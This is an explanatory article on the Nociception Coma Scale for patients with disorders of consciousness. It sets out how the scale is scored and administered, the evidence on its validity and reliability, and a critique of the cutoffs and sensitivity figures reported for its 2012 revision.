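# Nociception and felt pain in the Nociception Coma Scale for disorders of consciousness

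## Disorders of consciousness, nociception and pain

The Nociception Coma Scale is a bedside test for people with severe brain injuries who cannot communicate. An examiner presses hard on the patient's nail bed and scores the response, including movement, sounds, and changes in the eyes and face. The scale dates from 2010 and a revised version from 2012. It is meant to help clinicians detect and treat pain in these patients. Whether it can do so depends on how nociception, the nervous system's reaction to a harmful stimulus, relates to the felt experience of pain, because a patient can, at least in principle, show the reaction without feeling anything.

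### Coma, unresponsive wakefulness and minimal consciousness

A person has a disorder of consciousness when a severe brain injury, often from a blow to the head or loss of oxygen during a cardiac arrest, leaves them with no awareness, very little, or none that anyone can detect. The first stage is coma, in which the eyes stay closed, no stimulus wakes the patient, and there is no normal sleep-wake cycle. Coma usually lasts a few days or weeks, according to Kondziella, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *European Academy of Neurology guideline on the diagnosis of coma*.

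Some patients then open their eyes but show only reflexes. In 1972 neurologists began calling this the vegetative state, because the "vegetative" functions of the nervous system (breathing, digestion, temperature control, sleeping and waking) continue. Laureys, Celesia and colleagues (2010), in *Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, proposed the name in that title, abbreviated UWS, partly because so many people associated "vegetative" with "vegetable". They chose "unresponsive" over "unaware" because brain-imaging studies had by then made any general claim about awareness in these patients risky. The label describes what an examiner sees at the bedside and leaves open whether the patient experiences anything.

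Patients in a minimally conscious state (MCS) do something that reflexes cannot explain, such as following a mirror with their eyes. They do it inconsistently, but often enough for an examiner to elicit it again. Neurologists defined the category in 2002 and later divided it by whether patients show signs of language. In MCS minus, the patient may track an object or move a hand to the site of a painful stimulus, but does nothing that depends on understanding words. In MCS plus, the patient follows a command, says something intelligible, or intentionally but unreliably signals yes or no. A patient who can communicate accurately or use everyday objects correctly has "emerged" from MCS.

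Kondziella and colleagues think the border between UWS and MCS is probably gradual. Some other conditions look like a disorder of consciousness from the outside. People with locked-in syndrome are fully aware but almost completely paralysed, and communicate through their remaining eye movements. In cognitive motor dissociation, brain recordings show that a patient is following commands, although the body does not carry them out.

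### Diagnosis by behaviour

No test measures awareness directly, so the diagnosis rests on what patients do. The standard instrument is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R), a structured examination that takes 15 to 30 minutes and has six subscales. Each subscale runs from no response or a reflex at the bottom to behaviour that requires cognition at the top. Giacino, Bodien and Chatelle (2020), in *Coma Recovery Scale-Revised Administration and Scoring Guidelines*, mark the items that place a patient in each category:

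| Subscale (range) | Signs of MCS minus | Signs of MCS plus | Signs of emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory (0–4) | – | Follows commands (3, 4) | – |
| Visual (0–5) | Fixation (2), pursuit (3), reaching for an object (4) | Recognises objects (5) | – |
| Motor (0–6) | Localises a noxious stimulus (3), handles an object (4), automatic movements such as scratching the nose (5) | – | Uses objects correctly (6) |
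| Oromotor and verbal (0–3) | – | Intelligible words (3) | – |
| Communication (0–2) | – | Intentional but unreliable (1) | Accurate (2) |
| Arousal (0–3) | – | – | – |

The maximum total score is 23, and the total is used mainly to track recovery. Diagnosis depends on which items a patient passes, although a total of 10 or more indicates at least MCS, according to *Coma Recovery Scale* (2020), a sheet of frequently asked questions for the scale's users. For doubtful cases, the sheet's rule of thumb is that an examiner should credit a behaviour only if at least nine out of ten observers would agree that it met the criteria.

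The motor subscale already tests the response to a noxious stimulus. The examiner presses the ridge of a pencil into the cuticle and watches the limb. Slow, stereotyped bending or stretching scores 1 point, for abnormal posturing, and pulling the limb away scores 2, for flexion withdrawal. To test for localisation, which scores 3, the examiner squeezes a finger or toe for at least five seconds. The patient must reach the spot or the examiner's hand with another limb on at least two of four trials. Localisation alone is enough to classify a patient as minimally conscious. The Nociception Coma Scale uses the same levels for its own motor score, so when minimally conscious patients score higher on it than patients with UWS, part of the difference may follow from how the groups are defined.

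Behaviour is also a fallible guide to awareness. To show awareness, the patient has to be awake, have the drive to move and be able to move while the examiner is watching. Aphasia, sensory loss or severe muscle stiffness can each hide awareness. Giacino, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Practice guideline update recommendations summary*, put diagnostic error at around 40% and trace some of it to examinations without a standard scale. They also cite a study in which patients diagnosed with UWS had a 30% probability of showing behaviour suggestive of MCS if examined in the morning. Because timing affects what the examiner sees, users of the CRS-R may need as many as five sessions to see a patient's best performance. Even then, nobody can check the result against awareness itself. Kondziella and colleagues used standardised bedside examination, particularly the CRS-R, as their reference standard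 because the field has no gold standard.

### What the two words mean

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose definitions most of the field uses, defines nociception as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli", where a noxious stimulus is one that damages tissue or threatens to. The encoding may raise blood pressure or make a limb jerk away. It does not necessarily cause a sensation of pain, according to *Nociception versus Pain*, an explanatory page from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

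Pain, by contrast, is an experience. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...".

Six notes accompany the definition. Pain is always personal, and biological, psychological and social factors influence it to varying degrees. People learn the concept of pain through life experiences. Others should respect a person's report of pain. Pain usually has an adaptive role, though it can harm functioning and well-being. The other two notes matter most for patients who cannot speak. Pain and nociception are different phenomena, and "pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons". Speech is only one of several behaviours that express pain, so "inability to communicate does not negate the possibility" that a human or an animal feels it.

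According to the notes, a nervous system response to pressure on a nail does not prove that a patient with UWS is in pain, but the patient may be in pain even if they cannot report it.

The IASP's previous definition, from 1979, fitted such patients poorly. It covered experiences "described in terms of such damage", and critics objected that newborns and other people without speech cannot describe anything. An early redraft replaced "described" with "perceived", which risked excluding the same people. The task force then consulted the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued with two colleagues, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, that the old wording confused what it is to be in pain with how others can tell. The new definition covers only what pain is and includes no test for deciding who has it. The task force did not intend the notes as diagnostic criteria either.

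The note on sensory neurons also changed from a 2019 draft, which stated that the experience of pain cannot be reduced to activity in sensory pathways. The final wording is narrower because recent studies suggested that patterns of activity across brain regions may predict pain beyond what nociceptive input explains. The note therefore allows brain activity as evidence of pain, provided that the evidence is not only activity in sensory neurons.

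Cohen, Weisman and Quintner argue in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that the definition contradicts itself by tying pain to tissue damage and then allowing pain without it. They are concerned with people who say they are in pain when an observer can find no such damage. In patients with disorders of consciousness the situation is reversed, because the observer knows exactly what the noxious stimulus was but the patient makes no report of pain. When a person cannot report and the presence of pain is ambiguous, pain researchers by convention write "nociception", as Devor explained in a note on the IASP's terms. The word means that the nervous system has detected the stimulus and that pain may or may not have followed. The name of the Nociception Coma Scale fits this usage.

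### From the nail bed to the cortex

Pressure on a nail bed excites nociceptors, the nerve cells that encode noxious stimuli. Their thin fibres either have a light coat (A-delta fibres) of myelin, the insulation that speeds conduction, or have none (C fibres). Both types carry the signal to the dorsal horn, at the back of the spinal cord, and pass it to other neurons there.

The spinal cord can respond to a nociceptive signal without the brain. Dorsal horn neurons relay the signal to motor neurons, which pull the limb away, and to sympathetic neurons, which can speed the heart and raise blood pressure. UCSF places the main circuitry of nociception in the spinal cord, though the brain can amplify or suppress the cord's response.

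Other neurons carry the signal upward. Some of it reaches the brainstem, the level to which neurologists usually attribute abnormal posturing. The brainstem also sends signals back down, and cell groups such as the periaqueductal grey adjust how much of the nociceptive signal the spinal cord transmits. Damage to the brainstem can therefore change how a patient responds to the same pressure on a nail.

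The thalamus, deep in the brain, relays the signal to the cortex. From there, the sensory side of pain and its unpleasantness depend on partly different circuits, which Contrada, Morone and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients*. The lateral thalamus and the somatosensory cortex help distinguish the location, strength and type of stimulus. The medial thalamus, together with the insula, the cingulate cortex, the amygdala and other regions, contributes the sense of threat and the unpleasantness. Prefrontal areas and the hippocampus, among others, add expectation and memory. Once the cortex takes part, a patient may do more than withdraw, for example by reaching across with the other hand to the finger that hurts or saying something about it.

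A response can be good evidence of the sensory side of pain but much weaker evidence of its unpleasantness. The note to the 1979 definition of pain excluded sensations such as pricking if they are not unpleasant. When a patient's hand finds the squeezed finger, this shows that the brain has located the stimulus, but it is weaker evidence that the stimulus felt bad, which the definition requires for pain.

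The difficulty remains when looking for activity in brain regions associated with pain. Researchers have long called these regions the "pain matrix", but Contrada and colleagues point out that many of them also respond to striking but painless stimuli, shifts of attention and preparation for movement. In their view, conscious pain arises only when the brain integrates nociceptive signals across large networks, and a severe injury may destroy that integration while sparing earlier processing. Applying this hypothesis to a particular patient requires a measure of integration, and the link between that measure and consciousness is itself open to dispute.

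### Nociception without pain, pain without nociception

Surgery under general anaesthesia is a familiar example of nociception without pain. When the surgeon cuts, the patient's heart rate and blood pressure may rise. The nervous system has encoded the injury and the body has reacted, but the patient is unconscious and feels no pain.

Conversely, pain can occur without a noxious stimulus. People who have lost a leg may feel phantom limb pain in the missing foot, and a stroke may cause lasting pain by injuring the brain itself. Patients with disorders of consciousness could also have such pain, since all of them have injured brains. The Nociception Coma Scale cannot directly detect it because the scale scores responses to a stimulus, pressure on the nail.

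Much of our confidence in both examples comes from what people say. The amputee describes pain in the missing foot, and the surgical patient usually remembers no pain from the operation. The patient's report is imperfect evidence because anaesthetics also affect memory.

### The missing report

Self-report is the usual standard for pain. Raja and colleagues cite an earlier IASP task force on brain imaging, which concluded that scans can improve understanding of pain but cannot replace a person's verbal report.

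By definition, patients with UWS or MCS cannot reliably report whether they feel pain. A patient who correctly answers six questions of the type "Am I touching my ear right now?" earns the top communication score on the CRS-R and has emerged from MCS. A patient in MCS plus may nod or shake their head in reply, but the examiner credits these responses whether or not they are correct. A nod in answer to "Does it hurt?" is therefore weak evidence that the patient feels pain.

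These patients have many possible causes of pain, including fractures, surgical wounds, catheters and feeding tubes in the first weeks, and spasticity, stiffened joints and pressure ulcers later. Contrada and colleagues warn that outward signs can mislead, because paralysis or sedation may mute the response to a noxious stimulus and a patient may be agitated without being in pain. Giacino, Katz and colleagues recommend that clinicians always assess and treat pain in people with prolonged disorders of consciousness, but advise caution about any definitive conclusion on whether such patients feel pain or suffer. The American Academy of Neurology reaffirmed the guideline in July 2024. Clinicians therefore have to base treatment decisions on indirect evidence, and the kind that needs the least equipment is a patient's response to pressure on a fingernail.

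## What the scale scores and how the test is run

The original Nociception Coma Scale (NCS) gives a total between 0 and 12. Schnakers, Chatelle and colleagues (2010), at the University of Liège in Belgium, introduced it in *The nociception coma scale*. Clinicians already had observation scales for newborns and for people with dementia, but none for patients recovering from coma. The team started from the existing scales.

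Their early version also scored breathing. They dropped this because breathing is hard to judge reliably without a monitor, which many patients outside intensive care do not have, according to a guide to using the scale, *Pain issues in disorders of consciousness* (Chatelle, Thibaut and colleagues, 2014). Chatelle and colleagues are also wary of heart rate and similar measures, since earlier studies found that these did not follow people's own reports of pain and changed in much the same way after harmless and noxious stimuli. The scale therefore scores only behaviour that an examiner can see or hear.

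According to the guide, the developers put "nociception" in the name for two reasons. They wanted one scale for both patients in UWS, most of whom seemed to process the stimulus only at a low level, and patients in MCS, whose brain scans suggested more than that. They also thought it difficult to speak of pain when patients cannot report it. However, the group's 2012 paper on the revised scale has "nociceptive pain" in its title.

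### The items

Each of the four subscales runs from 0 to 3, and the examiner records the highest level the patient reaches on each.

| Points | Motor | Verbal | Visual | Facial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Localises the stimulus | Intelligible words | Fixation | Cry |
| 2 | Flexion withdrawal | Vocalisation | Eye movements | Grimace |
| 1 | Abnormal posturing | Groaning | Startle | Oral reflex or startle |
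| 0 | None, or limp | None | None | None |

The motor levels are the ones the CRS-R uses for noxious stimuli, from stereotyped posturing up to reaching for the pressed finger. A score of 0 does not show that the nervous system did not register the pressure. In the CRS-R guidelines, Giacino and colleagues attribute a lack of movement to muscles that are too stiff or too limp.

The published item list gives only labels for the other subscales, but the CRS-R guidelines define several of the same behaviours. Intelligible speech requires two different words, each with at least a consonant, a vowel and another consonant, so "mom" counts and "ma" does not. The words need not fit the situation, so by that standard a patient who says "that hurts" and one who names two household objects both score 3. Vocalisation is any other voiced sound. Groaning ranks below it, although a groan is the sound most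 people would associate with pain.

On the visual subscale, a startle is a blink or flutter of the eyelids right after the stimulus. Fixation means the eyes settle on something. The CRS-R tests this with a bright object and requires fixation for more than two seconds, whereas the NCS gives the patient nothing in particular to look at. The developers removed the visual subscale in 2012 because patients showed these responses about as often after a harmless tap as after the painful stimulus.

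The lowest facial level covers a startled face and reflex mouth movements such as clamping the jaw, pumping the tongue or chewing. A grimace scores 2 and a cry scores 3. These two items are the main thing the NCS adds to the CRS-R. Chatelle, Hauger and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Nociception and Pain in Participants*, applied noxious pressure to 85 patients and saw 38% grimace and 8% cry. When the examiners tapped the same patients on the hand, 6% grimaced and none cried.

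The levels rank responses by complexity. The 2023 review *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* classes groans and oral reflexes as reflex behaviour, and localisation, crying and intelligible words as higher-level behaviour. The scale does not measure how loud a groan is, how long a grimace lasts or how violently an arm jerks back. A patient whose motor score rises from 2 to 3 has made a more organised movement, but may or may not be in more pain.

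### A test from start to finish

The fullest description of the procedure comes from Chatelle, Majerus and colleagues (2012), in *A sensitive scale to assess nociceptive pain in patients*, who tested 64 patients. The whole sequence took less than five minutes:

1. The examiner waits until the patient's eyes are open without prompting, since a sleeping patient may not respond to anything.
2. For 60 seconds the examiner only watches, and scores whatever the patient does spontaneously.
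3. The examiner gives five quick taps on the top of each shoulder, watches for 10 seconds after each side, and scores again.
4. The examiner presses on the nail bed of each middle finger with a force gauge. The pressure rises gradually and lasts at least five seconds, but the examiner stops once the patient responds.
5. After each press the examiner watches for another 10 seconds. The better response of the two sides counts on each subscale, and the four subscores add up to the total.

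The scores at rest and after the taps are compared with the score after the press. If a patient already grimaces every few seconds, a grimace after the press is weak evidence that the press caused it. In the 64 patients, the average total was 0.92 at rest, 1.48 after the taps and 4.77 after the press. The small rise after the taps came from the eye score. Under pressure, the patients averaged 1.63 points for movement and 1.43 for the face, but only 0.37 for the voice, so most of them made no sound.

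Chatelle and colleagues always ran the steps in this order because the effects of a noxious stimulus last longer than those of a tap. With a fixed order, scores might rise simply because the examiner has been handling the patient for a few minutes. In the 2018 study, they varied the order of taps and pressure between patients and again found higher totals after the pressure, so handling alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

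The total score does not show how hard the examiner pressed. Because the examiner stops at the first response, a patient who pulls away from a light press scores 2, and so does one who pulls away only from a hard press. In the 2012 study, the pressure averaged 52.8 newtons per square centimetre, roughly the weight of 5.4 kilograms on an area the size of a fingernail, and did not differ between UWS and MCS patients. The method also varies between studies. The 2018 team used the squeeze and the pencil from the CRS-R and did not report using a force gauge.

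In everyday care, the stimulus is often something the patient has to undergo anyway. The 2014 guide advises clinicians to ask the family about earlier painful conditions, such as arthritis or gout, and then watch the patient for at least a minute before starting. The clinicians score the patient while a nurse gives care that may hurt, or while someone moves or presses a body part that may be the source of pain. Other clinicians have proposed choosing the stimulus to suit each patient.

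### Two patients with the same total

In an invented example, an examiner presses a finger on each of two patients. When his right middle finger is pressed, patient A blinks, then brings his left hand across and touches the finger. He makes no sound and his face stays still. Patient B's arm stretches out stiffly, and she blinks, groans and begins to chew.

| | Motor | Verbal | Visual | Facial | NCS total | Total without visual items |
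|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Patient B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Patients A and B have the same total as each other on both versions of the scale, but they responded differently. If Patient A repeats his reach, it is enough for a diagnosis of MCS. Patient B has shown only the lowest level of response on every subscale, and nothing that would change her diagnosis from UWS. A visitor would probably worry more about B, because she groaned. A doctor who reads "4" in both charts cannot tell which patient located the stimulus, which one made a sound, or whether either patient's face showed distress.

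Many other patients could also score 4, since 31 different combinations of the four subscores add up to it. This matters more because the 2018 data suggest that the subscores don't tend to rise and fall together. Chatelle and colleagues scored responses to the noxious stimulus on both the CRS-R and the revised NCS. The two motor scores had a correlation of 0.98, as expected from nearly identical items. But the CRS-R motor score had a correlation of only 0.10 with the NCS verbal score and 0.05 with the facial score, so how a patient moved was almost no guide to whether the patient would groan or grimace. The total seems to be more a tally of the different ways a patient can respond than a measure of a single quantity.

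For that reason a chart that lists the subscores is more useful than one with the total alone.

### The 2010 validation study

Schnakers and colleagues tried out the original scale on 48 patients between 20 and 82 years old, 28 of them in UWS and 20 in MCS. Seventeen had a traumatic injury. An examiner pressed on the fingernail, and the team scored the response on the NCS and on four established scales for people who cannot report pain:

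- the Neonatal Infant Pain Scale (NIPS), for newborns;
- the Faces, Legs, Activity, Cry, Consolability scale (FLACC), for infants and young children, which gives up to two points for each behaviour in its name;
- the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale (PAINAD);
- the Checklist of Nonverbal Pain Indicators (CNPI), also for people with dementia.

Patients who scored high on the Nociception Coma Scale (NCS) tended to score high on the other four scales. Two examiners scored 15 of the patients at the same time, and their agreement was good to excellent by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Patients in a minimally conscious state had higher NCS totals than patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. In the 2012 paper, Chatelle and colleagues reported that none of the other scales separated the two groups.

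The NCS's agreement with the four other scales is only limited evidence that it measures felt pain. The developers drew on scales of this kind when they wrote the NCS, and all five score similar facial, vocal and limb responses, so an examiner who scores one response on all of them should get similar results. A patient who can grimace without feeling anything would score higher on all five, and a paralysed patient may score low on all of them despite being in pain. To show that any of the scales tracks felt pain, researchers would need a check independent of these behaviours, but the obvious one, self-report, is unavailable in these patients.

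The older scales have a mixed record even in the populations clinicians designed them for. D'Agostino, Giannetta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Properties of Pain Scales in Inpatient Settings*, summarised research on 41 pain scales. For FLACC, they found five studies that supported its criterion validity, meaning agreement with an accepted standard, and six that provided poor evidence.

The developers presented the difference in scores between patients in UWS and MCS as a strength of the NCS. This difference shows that the scale has enough range to distinguish these patients, but part of it may come from the localisation item, which also helps to define MCS. It is also unclear why a measure of pain should separate the diagnoses, unless one already believes that patients in MCS feel more pain. A scale that measured how much behaviour a patient can produce would separate them just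 as well.

In the 2014 guide, Chatelle and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the 2010 study. The team scored patients only after a noxious stimulus, so some of the behaviour could have been spontaneous or a reaction to being touched. The 2012 procedure filled this gap by adding resting and tapping steps.

### Whether examiners agree

Reliability can mean either inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different examiners give the same patient the same score, or internal consistency, the extent to which scores on the parts of a scale correlate. The example of patients A and B already raised doubts about internal consistency.

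Vink, Eskes and colleagues (2014), in *Nurses assessing pain with the Nociception Coma Scale*, tested how closely nurses, the people most likely to use the scale, agreed in their scores. They filmed 10 patients at rest, during touch and during a noxious stimulus that was part of their daily treatment. Twenty-seven nurses from three Dutch university hospitals each watched between 9 and 12 of the 30 recordings, producing 270 assessments. The intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.95 for the total score on both versions of the scale and between 0.87 and 0.95 for the individual items. Nurses with more experience with brain injury did not agree noticeably better.

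The figure of 0.95 is an "average measures" value, so it describes the mean score of a group of nurses, in which individual errors partly cancel out. Usually only one nurse scores a patient at the bedside. Each recording had about nine viewers. If the groups were of that size, the standard conversion (the Spearman–Brown formula) gives 0.95 / (9 − 8 × 0.95), or about 0.68, for one nurse scoring alone. The mix of recordings also raises the figure, because nurses can easily agree that a patient lying still scores close to 0 and that a patient in the middle of a noxious procedure scores higher, but find it harder to tell a 3 from a 4.

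Vink, Lucas and colleagues (2017), in *Clinimetric properties of the Nociception Coma Scale (-Revised)*, searched for every study of the scale's measurement properties up to August 2015 and found eight. One research group had carried out nearly all of them, and nearly all lacked a sample size calculation. The reviewers nevertheless rated the methods from fair to excellent and called both versions of the scale valid and useful for assessing "nociceptive behaviour", a term that does not imply felt pain. They also cautioned that members of different professions may score the same patient differently.

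D'Agostino and colleagues reached a less favourable view in 2025 from the same evidence, since the 2017 review was their only source on the scale:

| Property | NCS (5 studies, 166 patients) | NCS-R (5 studies, 182 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Inter-rater reliability | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Construct and convergent validity | Sufficient | Sufficient |
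| Response to change | Sufficient | Sufficient |

The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both used the COSMIN checklist, a set of standards for judging health measures. Reviewers using it rate how well a study was conducted separately from how good its result was, so a well-conducted study can show poor reliability. The rating for inter-rater reliability rests on three studies of adequate or doubtful quality for the original scale and on a single adequate study for the revised one. D'Agostino and colleagues recommended only three of the 41 scales for use, and neither version of the NCS is among them.

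Better examiner training might not fix the scale's poor internal consistency. Scores on its four items, which cover the limbs, voice, eyes and face, may not correlate because a patient's brain injury has spared one pathway and destroyed another. That would be a reason not to rely heavily on the total score. Poor agreement between examiners matters for care because a change of a point or two between the morning and evening shifts may reflect a change of nurse.

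### A version for patients on a ventilator

A breathing tube through the mouth or nose passes between the vocal cords and prevents speech, so the verbal subscale is useless in much of intensive care. In 2019 a French team replaced that subscale with a score for how well the patient tolerates the ventilator. The score is 0 if the patient tolerates it, 1 if the patient coughs but tolerates it most of the time, 2 if the patient fights it and ventilation works only some of the time, and 3 if staff cannot control the ventilation. The motor and facial subscales are unchanged, so the total still runs from 0 to 9.

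*Reliability and Validation Study of the Spanish Translation* (López-López, Robleda-Font and colleagues, 2025) tested this version on 207 patients in the intensive care units of four university hospitals in Spain. All of them had received painkillers, sedatives or both. Two observers independently scored each patient before, during and after suction of the windpipe, pressure on the nail bed of each hand, and a harmless rub with gauze. The observers agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations of 0.985 or more, which is much better than the earlier reviews would suggest. The median total was 5 during suction, 3 during nail-bed pressure, and 0 during the rub.

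Overall, the totals separated the noxious procedures from the rub very well. The area under the curve was 0.952, so a randomly chosen noxious procedure has about a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen rub (counting ties as half).

Total scores were higher during suction than during nail-bed pressure, but roughly half of that gap comes from the ventilator item, on which patients averaged about 1.4 points during suction and 0.3 during pressure. Suction irritates the airway and makes people cough. The higher total may therefore depend partly on where the stimulus was applied, and a clinician should not conclude from it that suction hurt more. Internal consistency was also lowest during suction, at about 0.65.

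When they planned the study, López-López and colleagues described patients undergoing a noxious procedure as "patients with pain" and those receiving the rub as patients without it. With those labels, an area under the curve of 0.952 shows that the scores distinguish between the two procedures, but staff already know which one a patient is undergoing. The researchers acknowledge that they had no gold standard for pain, so they could not compare the scores with pain itself.

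### Scores taken at rest

Every study so far has scored what patients do when something happens to them. Draulans, Utens and colleagues (2026), in *Spasticity in Prolonged Disorders of Consciousness*, used the revised scale differently. They followed 126 patients through a Dutch rehabilitation programme of up to 14 weeks and recorded the NCS-R "at rest", during the CRS-R examination. They read higher totals as higher levels of possible discomfort or pain. (They also give the range as 0 to 12, which belongs to the original scale.)

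Physiotherapists graded the patients' spasticity by moving their limbs and judging the resistance. Patients with more spasticity tended to have higher NCS-R totals, with a correlation of 0.33 on admission and 0.54 at discharge. Draulans and colleagues present this as an association between spasticity and pain or discomfort, and do not claim to know which causes the other.

Their reading goes beyond what the scale tests, because without a stimulus a patient has nothing to localise or withdraw from, and the higher motor scores lose their meaning. A stiff, bent arm could also earn a point for abnormal posturing, so part of the correlation could come from counting the same stiffness twice. The 2014 guide allows clinicians to take grimaces and cries at rest into account. But Chatelle and colleagues warn there that damage deep in the brain can make a patient cry constantly for no relevant reason,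 and they want the examiner to see the behaviour again while moving or pressing the part that may hurt.

Patients are still worth watching at rest, because spasticity or a pressure ulcer may hurt all day, and a patient who seems undisturbed may be receiving noxious input the whole time. But the observer does not know whether this is happening, so a resting score is uncertain evidence even of nociception. The physiotherapists in the Dutch study were already stretching each patient's limbs to grade spasticity. If someone had scored the NCS-R during those stretches and compared it with the score at rest, the study would have tested a response to a known stimulus.

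## The revision of 2012 and the cutoffs of 4, 3 and 2

Clinicians need a cutoff to tell whether a total on the scale counts as high, but researchers have proposed several, and the same patient can fall above one and below another. In *A sensitive scale to assess nociceptive pain* (2012), Chatelle, Majerus and colleagues derived cutoffs of 4 and 3 from the 64 patients they had scored at rest, after taps on the shoulders and after a press on the fingernail. Based on the same data, they dropped the visual items to produce the revised scale, the NCS-R.

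Twenty-seven patients were in UWS and 37 were in MCS. The brain damage came from trauma in 22 patients, lack of oxygen in 20, and strokes, infections or other causes in the rest. The injury was less than a month old in 21 patients and up to six years old in others.

### How researchers choose a cutoff

Suppose an examiner taps and then presses each of 20 patients, and scores them both times. The numbers here are invented. For every possible cutoff, one can count how many pressed patients reach it and how many tapped patients stay below it:

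| Cutoff | Pressed patients who reach it | Tapped patients who stay below it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 95% | 55% |
| 2 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65% | 95% |
| 4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 40% | 100% |

With a higher cutoff, fewer taps are counted as presses, but more presses are missed. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with sensitivity on one axis and the false alarm rate (100% minus specificity) on the other. A common rule is to choose the cutoff with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which gives a cutoff of 2 in this example.

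In the research on the NCS-R cutoffs of 4, 3 and 2, the ROC curve classifies cases by what the examiner did. Cases in which the examiner pressed count as positive and those in which the examiner tapped count as negative, regardless of what the patient felt. A sensitivity of 90% therefore means that the cutoff identifies 90% of presses, not that the scale detects 90% of pain.

*Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool-Neuro in brain-injured adults* reports curves with a different reference, the patients' own pain ratings. These patients were in intensive care but could rate their pain from 0 to 10 on a scale of faces, so the researchers could test how well an observer's score identified those who reported any pain, or pain of 5 or more. Researchers cannot draw such curves for patients in UWS or MCS, because these patients cannot rate their own pain.

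Chatelle and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that some patients may have felt pain when tapped, even though the study excluded anyone with a documented bruise or fracture of the arm. They argued that this cannot have happened often, because scores after the taps would then have been as high as scores after the press. This argument assumes that patients who feel pain score higher, which a study of the scale would need to establish.

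### Why the visual items went

The average scores in the three conditions were as follows. The last row adds up the three subscales that remained.

| Subscale | At rest | After taps | After the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 0.14 | 0.21 | 1.63 |
| Verbal | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Facial | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.43 |
| Visual | 0.34 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| Motor, verbal and facial together | 0.57 | 0.52 | 3.43 |

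Most of the rise in the visual score came with the taps, presumably because a touch on the shoulder is enough to make a patient blink or look around. Chatelle and colleagues also compared startles, eye movements and fixation separately, and none was significantly more frequent after the press.

The visual score rose slightly, from 0.98 with taps to 1.25 with the press. The p-value was 0.02, just above the 0.017 threshold the team used to correct for multiple comparisons. The study therefore doesn't rule out a small effect of the press on visual responses. That would be a poor reason to keep the visual items, though, because they added almost a full point to the average tapped patient's total. Without them, a tapped patient scores about the same as a patient left alone.

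### The cutoffs of 4 and 3

For all 64 patients together, the best cutoff on the revised scale was 4, with a sensitivity of 73% (the share of presses correctly identified) and a specificity of 97% (the share of taps correctly excluded). When the team analyzed each diagnosis separately, the best cutoff was again 4 for patients in MCS, with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 95%. For patients in UWS it was 3, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 89%.

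UWS patients needed a lower cutoff because they responded less. Their totals after the press ranged from 1 to 4, compared with 2 to 8 for MCS patients. A cutoff of 4 would have missed many presses in the UWS group.

Separate cutoffs have an odd consequence for the two invented patients from the previous section, who both total 3 on the revised scale. Patient B, who showed only the lowest level of response on every subscale, has a diagnosis of UWS, so her cutoff is 3 and she counts as a responder. If patient A has a diagnosis of MCS, his cutoff is 4 and he counts as a non-responder, even though he located the stimulus.

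Separate cutoffs make sense as long as they are used only to distinguish responses to a press from responses to a tap. A score of 3 is much more typical of a press than of a tap in patients in UWS, but is a weak response to a press in patients in MCS. It would be absurd to conclude that a patient in UWS who scores 3 is more likely to be in pain than a patient in MCS with the same score. Clinicians also need to know the diagnosis before they can choose a cutoff, and that diagnosis is often wrong.

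### A rise in sensitivity that the arithmetic rules out

With the visual items included, the reported cutoff was also 4 and the specificity also 97%, but the sensitivity was only 46%. Chatelle and colleagues cited the rise from 46% to 73% as evidence that the revised scale is more sensitive.

Removing the visual items cannot raise sensitivity if the cutoff stays at 4. No item carries a negative score, so anyone who scores at least 4 without the visual items also scores at least 4 with them. If only 46% of pressed patients reached the cutoff on the longer scale, no more than 46% could reach it on the shorter one.

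The team must therefore have applied the cutoff differently in the two analyses, and the paper does not explain how. The methods section defines a positive result as a total "above" the cutoff, so a cutoff of 4 requires a score of 5 or more. This is roughly consistent with the results on the original scale, because the average after the press was 4.77 and a little under half of the patients could have scored 5 or more.

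On the revised scale, even "4 or more" is too strict to match the other numbers. A sensitivity of 73% means 47 of the 64 patients were positive. About 31 were in MCS (83% of 37), which leaves 16 in UWS. Under this rule, those 16 must all have scored exactly 4, the highest total in their group. Even if every other patient had the lowest score that the published ranges and percentages allow, the average would be 3.67, but the published subscores add up to 3.43. A rule of "3 or more" would fit, but it is a guess that this rule was used.

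Dropping the visual items may still have improved the scale. They raise total scores after a tap almost as much as after a press, so including them requires a higher cutoff to keep false alarms low, and a higher cutoff misses more presses. Removing them allows a lower cutoff at the same specificity. A comparison at equal specificity could validly show higher sensitivity without the visual items, but the paper would have to report a different cutoff for each version of the scale.

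Later publications disagree about whether the revision changed the scale's sensitivity. The 2023 review *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* states that removing the visual subscale does not alter sensitivity. López-López and colleagues write that the revision raised it from 46% to between 83% and 96%. Their comparison uses a single figure for all patients on the old scale and separate figures for each diagnostic group on the new one.

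### From a press to a treatment rule

Cutoffs had a clinical use early on. *Pain (Nociception Coma Scale)*, a glossary page from the University of Liège's magazine Le 15e jour, describes a rule for the original 12-point scale under which patients who score 7 or higher must be treated. Staff start with weak painkillers and move to stronger ones until the score stays below 7.

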